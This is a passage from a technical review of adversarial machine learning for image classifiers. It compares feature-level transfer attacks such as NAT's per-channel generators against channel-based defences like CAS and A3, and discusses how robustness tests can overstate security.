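The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares many of these attacks under one protocol, with 1,000 images, a ResNet-50 as the default substitute, a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps. Most attacks also use momentum. The reported average covers four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences, and includes the ResNet-50 itself.

BFA had the highest average success rate among the attacks that change the objective for each image, at 71.6%, followed by P2FA at 69.3%. BFA's lead comes from its results on some of the transformers and defences. It fooled the standard vision transformer 52.7% of the time, compared with 43.7% for P2FA, but P2FA did better on VGG-16, at 97.9% to 94.1%. Perturbation decay, which shrinks the feature shift before passing it to the upper layers, averaged about 63%, and RPA about 60%. The benchmark's results don't include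 SAFER or NAT.

FIA and NAA both averaged only about 40% in the benchmark, barely more than the 38.3% of an output attack with momentum. With a 152-layer residual network as the substitute, FIA had fooled Inception-v3 85.3% of the time in its own paper and 80.6% in Luo and colleagues' tests, but it managed only 40.2% in the benchmark, where the substitute was ResNet-50. The output attack's success rate fell much less, from 57.2% in the FIA paper to 37.4% in the benchmark. The choice of attacked layer could explain part of FIA's drop, as could differences between the networks or in the code. Until someone finds the cause, the ranking reflects these particular implementations as much as the ideas behind them.

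Wang and colleagues conclude that the key to transfer is to find and attack the most critical features that don't depend on the model. But in the same benchmark, Nakka and Salzmann's generator averaged 75.1%, more than BFA, although it maximises an unweighted distance over a whole layer. This shows that importance weights aren't necessary for strong transfer, but it isn't a controlled test of weighting, because a generator learns from many training images while the other attacks work on one image at a time.

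Weighted attacks also compete with attacks outside the feature-level family. OPS, the best attack that transforms the input, averaged 91.2%. It also applies random perturbations to the image while calculating derivatives. The protocol fixes the number of steps but not how many derivatives an attack may calculate at each step.

### One generator for each channel

An attack on a whole layer may disturb few of its channels. *NAT* examines how Nakka and Salzmann's generator affects a 512-channel layer of VGG-16. One channel shifted greatly, a handful shifted moderately, and 424 hardly changed. The researchers then synthesised images that strongly activate each of the eight most disturbed channels. All eight images showed similar circular textures, and so did the generator's perturbations, whatever the input photograph.

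The objective may encourage a generator to concentrate on one channel, because it maximises the squared distance. Shifting one channel by 10 adds 100, while shifting ten channels by 1 each adds only 10. Once a generator has found one sensitive channel, training therefore puts little pressure on it to find others. The detailed count comes from one generator on one layer, but *NAT* also shows that the generator from *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, which minimises cosine similarity, produces much the same circles.

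The proposed remedy is to train a separate generator for each channel. The generator for channel j maximises

‖F_j(x′) − F_j(x)‖²

where F_j is the channel's whole feature map. The full procedure is:

1. Train all 512 generators briefly, on about 3% of ImageNet's training images. This takes 15 minutes for each one, or 128 hours in total.
2. Test them on a held-out network, DenseNet-121 in the main experiments, and keep the 40 that transfer best.
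3. Train those 40 on all the training images.
4. Use them against the target in order of their rank.

The table compares the results with those of the two whole-layer generators, at a budget of 10. The figures for the ImageNet networks are the percentages of images whose predicted label changed, so higher means a stronger attack. The figures for the bird, car and aircraft classifiers are accuracies after the attack, so lower means a stronger attack.

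| Targets | Cosine, whole layer | Distance, whole layer | NAT, 1 attempt | NAT, 10 attempts | NAT, 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 64.8 | 71.5 | 84.0 | 93.9 | 96.2 |
| 7 transformers | 18.9 | 15.5 | 25.0 | 44.9 | 53.5 |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 32.7 | 35.4 | 53.6 | 74.1 | 79.1 |
| 9 fine-grained classifiers (accuracy) | 50.9 | 50.1 | 40.9 | 18.0 | 12.4 |

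Only the single-attempt column is a fair comparison, because the whole-layer generators got one attempt each. With ten attempts, the attacker submits ten versions of each photograph and succeeds if any one of them fools the target. Ten whole-layer generators, trained on different layers or from different starting weights, would also do better than one. The extra attempts don't help an attacker who has to succeed the first time.

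The extra attempts also help less than independent ones would. Ten independent attempts on a transformer, each with a 25% chance of success, would succeed at least once 94% of the time. The measured figure is 44.9%, so the generators tend to fail on the same photographs.

DenseNet-121 is both the held-out network and one of the 16 convolutional targets, which gives NAT a small unfair advantage. Excluding it makes little difference, with NAT's single-attempt average then at 83.6%, compared with 70.6% for the distance generator.

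### Does the gain come from singling out a channel?

Disturbing one channel isn't enough to explain the improvement, because the choice of channel makes a large difference. The generator for channel 250, which ranked first, changed the label of 89.1% of images on ResNet-152 and 91.0% on DenseNet-121, while the generator for channel 241 changed 66.7% and 85.7%. *NAT* notes that the circles drawn by the whole-layer generators resemble the channel 241 generator's pattern. The whole-layer distance generator also had almost the same success as that generator, at 68.5% and 84.6%. So the whole-layer attack seems to behave like an attack on one concept, and attacking that concept deliberately brings no clear benefit.

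The researchers repeated the selection with other networks in place of DenseNet-121. In the published lists, 32 of the 40 channels selected with ResNet-152 were also selected with DenseNet-121, while two random selections of 40 from 512 would share about three. Even when the researchers used only VGG-16, the substitute itself, 20 of the 40 channels matched the DenseNet-121 list. Some channels therefore produce perturbations that transfer widely, and an attacker can identify many of them without a second network.

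*NAT* takes the success of the attack as a sign that different networks have similar channels. The overlap between the lists is consistent with this, but certain textures may also confuse most networks, whether or not they have a channel corresponding to the one in VGG-16. In AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer, most channels had no close counterpart even in another AlexNet. The experiments record only the targets' predictions, so they can't show which of the targets' channels the perturbations disturbed.

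*NAT* also covers only one layer of one substitute, because training hundreds of generators takes a lot of compute. Some of the 40 generators may target similar concepts. The nine fine-grained target models all have residual backbones, which may make them easier to attack together.

### Three assumptions about the target

Averaging relies on the object being where many channels are active together. Wei and colleagues tested this directly, and the summed maps usually located the object. But disturbing the located object doesn't always fool the target, as the mixed results with DINO's attention weights showed.

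Weighting requires the substitute's derivatives to pick out features that other networks also use. FIA's masks test only whether a feature stays important to the substitute when parts of the image are missing. Two networks could each have stable weights and still rely on different features. The evidence that networks share these weights is mainly example heat maps and the attacks' success. A more direct test would calculate the target's weights for the original image and check whether the altered image also lowers the target's weighted sum.

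Singling out one channel assumes that the target model also represents that channel's concept. Researchers could test this by matching VGG-16's channels with DenseNet-121's and checking whether the channels with close counterparts also produce the perturbations that transfer best.

The choice also depends on what the attacker knows. FIA and NAA need a category score from the substitute, but an ImageNet substitute may not have the target's category, such as a particular model of car. The attacker could use the substitute's best guess instead, but the comparisons of FIA, NAA and SAFER above used only ImageNet targets. The averaging correction and NAT need no label, and both have results for the same bird classifier, a SENet-154, with VGG-16 as the substitute and a budget of 10. Averaging lowered its accuracy to 41.1%, and NAT lowered it to 37.6% in one attempt. This gap of 3.5 points is too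 little evidence to rank the two approaches, because it comes from one classifier and NAT also attacked a different layer and used a second network to choose its channels.

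## What can defenders do with these findings?

If adversarial images disturb some channels more than others, a defender can try to reduce the influence of those channels. Most defences of this kind build on adversarial training. At each training step, a short attack looks for a perturbation within the budget that raises the loss, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. The attack is usually PGD, which works like I-FGSM but starts from a random point within the budget. The results below for channel-level defences use a budget of 8.

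### Suppressing the channels a category doesn't need

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) compared how original and adversarial images activate the 512 channels before the output of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They counted a channel as active if the average of its feature map exceeded 1% of the highest average.

In a normally trained network, adversarial images activated the channels more strongly and more evenly than the original images did. Channels that rarely responded to a category's original images often responded to the adversarial ones, while the category's usual channels responded less often. Adversarial training mostly removed the difference in strength, but some rarely used channels still responded to adversarial images.

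These images came from PGD, which attacks the output. Other attacks may change activations differently. Dispersion reduction, for example, is designed to make a layer's activations more uniform, which doesn't necessarily make them stronger.

The defence, Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS), adds a small module after one layer:

1. Average each feature map.
2. Feed the averages to a linear classifier, which has one weight per channel for each category.
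3. Multiply each feature map by its weight for the correct category during training, or for the category the small classifier predicts when the network is in use.
4. Pass the adjusted maps to the next layer.

The small classifier trains along with the network, and its own classification loss, multiplied by a constant, is added to the usual one.

Suppose a layer has channels for wings, fur and sky, with weights of 1, −0.5 and 0.1 for "bird" and −0.5, 1 and 0.1 for "dog". A bird photograph with channel averages of 4, 1 and 2 scores 3.7 for bird and −0.8 for dog, so the module applies the bird weights. If an attack raises the fur average to 3, bird still scores higher, at 2.7 to 1.2, and the module multiplies the fur channel by −0.5, which changes its average to −1.5. But if the attack raises the fur average to 6, dog scores higher, at 4.2 to 1.2, and the module applies the dog weights, which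 keep the fur and suppress the wings.

The second case is common. When Bai and colleagues used PGD to attack the small classifier itself, it classified only 47.99% of the images correctly.

The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the end of training. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training, and C&W is an attack designed to raise a wrong category's score above the correct category's score. AutoAttack is a standard test that combines four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

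| Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.27 | 46.50 | 48.97 | 41.90 |
| With CAS | 86.79 | 48.88 | 53.33 | 44.74 |
| TRADES | 83.50 | 52.80 | 50.90 | 47.46 |
| With CAS | 85.83 | 55.99 | 67.17 | 48.38 |
| MART | 82.16 | 52.67 | 49.44 | 45.45 |
| With CAS | 86.95 | 54.37 | 63.16 | 46.39 |

With TRADES, CAS gained 16 points against C&W but less than one against AutoAttack. The network therefore classified at least 18 of every 100 images correctly under C&W even though another perturbation within the same budget could fool it. Adding CAS to ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy even more against NAttack, a query-based attack, from 45.05% to 83.32%. Bai and colleagues explain that CAS widens the gap between the correct category's score and the others, which hinders attacks that work on this gap. These attacks find fewer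 of the harmful perturbations, but most of those perturbations still exist.

The multiplication seems necessary for the PGD gain. Training the small classifier without using its weights lowered accuracy under PGD to 44.20%, below adversarial training alone. CAS helped most after the last of ResNet-18's four blocks, but after the second block it reduced accuracy under PGD to 40.26%. Bai and colleagues suggest that shallow layers give poor estimates of a channel's importance to a category, which makes sense if those layers' features are shared by many categories.

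### Later channel defences under AutoAttack

A network can be much more accurate under PGD than under AutoAttack, even without a channel module. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack for the same training method. A network trained against one-step FGSM images scored 84.89% on unaltered images and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

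Later channel defences are designed to be more selective. CIFS (2021) suppresses channels that count against the predicted category and strengthens those that support it. FSR (2023) separates features into robust and non-robust parts, and adjusts the non-robust part instead of discarding it because it may still contain useful information. FTA2C (2026) refines this adjustment by bringing the features of original and altered images closer together.

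Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) retested these methods alongside their own, A3, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. The table gives percentage accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training.

| Added defence | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04 | 49.12 | 44.28 |
| CAS | 82.45 | 50.02 | 43.40 |
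| CIFS | 80.62 | 51.30 | 43.65 |
| FSR | 82.78 | 51.45 | 45.92 |
| FTA2C | 82.35 | 52.03 | 45.42 |
| A3 | 84.37 | 58.66 | 47.28 |

The full comparison covers 18 combinations of dataset, network and training method. Under AutoAttack, CAS and CIFS did worse than the baseline with no added defence in all 18. FSR improved on that baseline in 14 and FTA2C in 11, mostly by small amounts.

The CAS results from Gonçalves and colleagues contradict the small AutoAttack gains that Bai and colleagues reported. Gonçalves and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, though they used the official code and recommended settings. They also trained for 100 passes through the data, while the original study used 200. The retest results are too consistent to be chance, but a difference in training could have affected all 18 combinations. In both studies, the large gains against C&W don't carry over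 to AutoAttack.

A3 predicts a mask that divides the channels into two groups and then scales each group down by a different amount. If s₁ is the total activation in the layer and s₂ is the total in the masked channels, it calculates

f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

and multiplies the masked channels by 1 − f and the others by f. With totals of 1,000 and 100, f is about 0.67, so the masked channels keep a third of their activation and the others keep two thirds. During training, A3 also produces an amplified version of the activations, and the loss rewards the network when this version predicts worse than the scaled-down one.

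A3 beat the baseline under AutoAttack in all 18 combinations, but most of that gain doesn't seem to come from scaling the channels. When Gonçalves and colleagues switched off the module in the trained ResNet-18, accuracy fell by 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. That left 2.4 points of the 3-point gain over the baseline, so the extra training losses probably account for most of the gain.

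They also checked for obfuscated gradients, which occur when a defence makes the derivatives misleading without removing the harmful perturbations. More PGD steps and larger budgets lowered accuracy, and AutoAttack's query-based attack was weaker than its three white-box attacks. Both results suggest that the gradients were not obfuscated, but A3 still more than doubled the gap between PGD and AutoAttack, from 4.8 points to 11.4.

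A3's best AutoAttack result on CIFAR-10 was 51.62%, with a larger network. On Tiny ImageNet, the best result of any method compared was 21.35%. Channel defences in 2026 therefore add a few percentage points to adversarial training but still leave the network easy to fool on many images.

*MeanSparse* (2024) changes the channels after adversarial training by replacing any activation close to its channel's average with the average itself. If the average is 2 and the chosen band is 0.1 either side, 1.93 and 2.08 both become 2, so a perturbation that moves the activation between them has no effect on later layers. The derivative is also zero inside the band, which can block gradient-based attacks, so a fair test needs attacks that can get around this.

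### Robust networks as substitutes

Adversarial training changes which features a network uses, and this can help attackers. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) crafted targeted attacks on ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained at different strengths. They measured strength by the length of the training perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.1 spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel image changes each value by less than a tenth of one step on a 255-step brightness scale.

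The attacks themselves had a budget of 16. The table shows how often each target gave the attacker's chosen label.

| Target | Normally trained substitute | Strength 0.1 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (trained on captioned images) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Even very slight adversarial training made the attacks much more transferable. Attacks succeeded most often at a training strength of about 0.1 for convolutional targets and at a higher strength for transformers. Success fell again when training was stronger than that.

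Springer and colleagues also recorded the targets' activations, which most studies of feature-level attacks don't do. They altered 990 images so that, in the substitute's layer before the output, each had activations similar to those of one of ten other images. They then measured how similar each pair's activations were in the target. For the vision transformer, average cosine similarity rose from 0.066 with a normal substitute to 0.206 at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5, then fell to 0.086 at strength 5. The other targets showed a similar rise and fall.

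This is good evidence that slightly robust networks share more of their final features with other networks, but it doesn't cover the middle layers. Springer and colleagues suggest that small perturbations easily manipulate some of the features normal networks use. Very robust networks ignore many of those features, so an attack crafted on a very robust network doesn't disturb them.

The best substitute is different when the target is also adversarially trained. In tests on targets trained at strength 3, attacks from normal networks didn't transfer, and success increased with the substitute's robustness. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise finds that adversarially trained networks are especially effective at attacking one another. It also finds that they are better substitutes overall, and warns that widespread adversarial training could give attackers many powerful substitutes. Springer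 and colleagues' results suggest that their advantage as substitutes depends on how strong the training was. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares substitutes from 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks and uses one of median robustness as its default.

A company that publishes a robust network may therefore make its own product safer and other people's networks easier to attack.

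### Protecting a classifier built on a public encoder

Publishing a pretrained encoder creates a more direct risk, because anyone can use it to craft perturbations, and its early layers often change little during fine-tuning. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that its attack, AdvEncoder, still worked after full fine-tuning and after pruning, which removes some of the weights. Adversarial training of the encoder had no effect on the version of the attack that adds a visible patch. It slightly weakened the version that perturbs the whole image, but a larger perturbation overcame this.

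In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how the owner of the finished classifier can defend it. They built traffic-sign classifiers from ImageNet encoders and attacked them with AdvEncoder and with Ban and Dong's low-layer attack. The attacker had the encoder but neither its training data nor the traffic-sign images.

| Defence | Attack success | Cost |
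|---|---|---|
| Blur, noise, compression and other image changes, at full strength | Above 40% for AdvEncoder; above 55% for the low-layer attack except with Gaussian blur | Large loss of accuracy; over 50% on average for fog and snow even at the mildest setting |
| Pruning | Slightly lower once at least 60% of weights are gone | Accuracy already down by nearly 30% |
| Distillation (training a new network to imitate the encoder) | Above 50% on average | Noticeable loss of accuracy |
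| Adversarial training of the final linear layer only | Above 50% on average | Noticeable loss of accuracy |

If a defender trains only the final layer, the attacker has an exact copy of nearly the whole target. Adversarially training all the layers made the classifiers somewhat more robust but notably less accurate on ordinary images. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the encoder losing general features it had learned from much more data.

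Their own method, Gen-AF, is designed to preserve those features. It first runs adversarial training with a very low learning rate for the encoder and a normal one for the classifier, while keeping unaltered images in roughly the same positions relative to one another in feature space. It then measures how much each layer contributes to robustness, freezes the important layers and fine-tunes the others on ordinary images.

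Zhou and colleagues report high accuracy on both original and altered images, across six datasets and ten ways of training the encoder. All five attacks they used were universal. An attack that tailors the perturbation to each image and chooses its layers to suit the encoder would be a harder test.

Fine-tuning the whole encoder instead of freezing it can weaken a low-layer attack even without a special defence, as Zheng and colleagues found with DINO.

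### What a robustness test can miss

Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on robustness, because another attack may fool the network on different images. Suppose an output attack fools a network on 40 of 100 images and a feature-level attack fools it on 45, with 20 in common. The network's accuracy is 60% under the first attack and 55% under the second, but it classifies only 35% of the images correctly under both.

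AutoAttack applies this principle, but all four of its attacks work from the network's output. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes an attack called LAFEAT that uses derivatives from intermediate features and succeeds against adversarially trained networks more often than conventional attacks do. Better searches can also find perturbations that AutoAttack misses. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) tested 47 defended networks with a method that adapts its starting points to each network, and describes this method as more reliable than AutoAttack.

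A feature-level test at one fixed layer can be just as misleading. An owner who tested a DINO classifier only with the low-layer attack, because it had worked well on MAE, would have missed the weakness in DINO's middle layers.

Transfer tests depend on the substitute in the same way. Bai and colleagues attacked their defended networks with images crafted on a normally trained ResNet-50, and the network with CAS scored 85.80%, one point below its accuracy without an attack. Springer and colleagues' results suggest that this substitute was poorly suited to attacking an adversarially trained target, so the test should have included robust substitutes too.

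The attack also has to account for the defence. Two earlier activation defences looked strong until researchers used attacks that allow for randomness or misleading derivatives. One, kWTA, keeps only the largest activations in each layer. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, its accuracy was 50.72% under ordinary PGD but 16.72% under a version that averages derivatives. The other, SAP, drops activations at random, and its accuracy fell from 46.35% to 19.98%.

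Attacking the activations directly can instead make a network look more vulnerable than it is. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that networks that were robust to input perturbations were still highly vulnerable to perturbations of their inner layers. But an attacker who can only alter pixels may be unable to produce those activations. The paper's own attack based on inner layers performed about as well as PGD. Perturbing activations can help a tester find weak layers, but the reported accuracy should come from altered images within the pixel budget.
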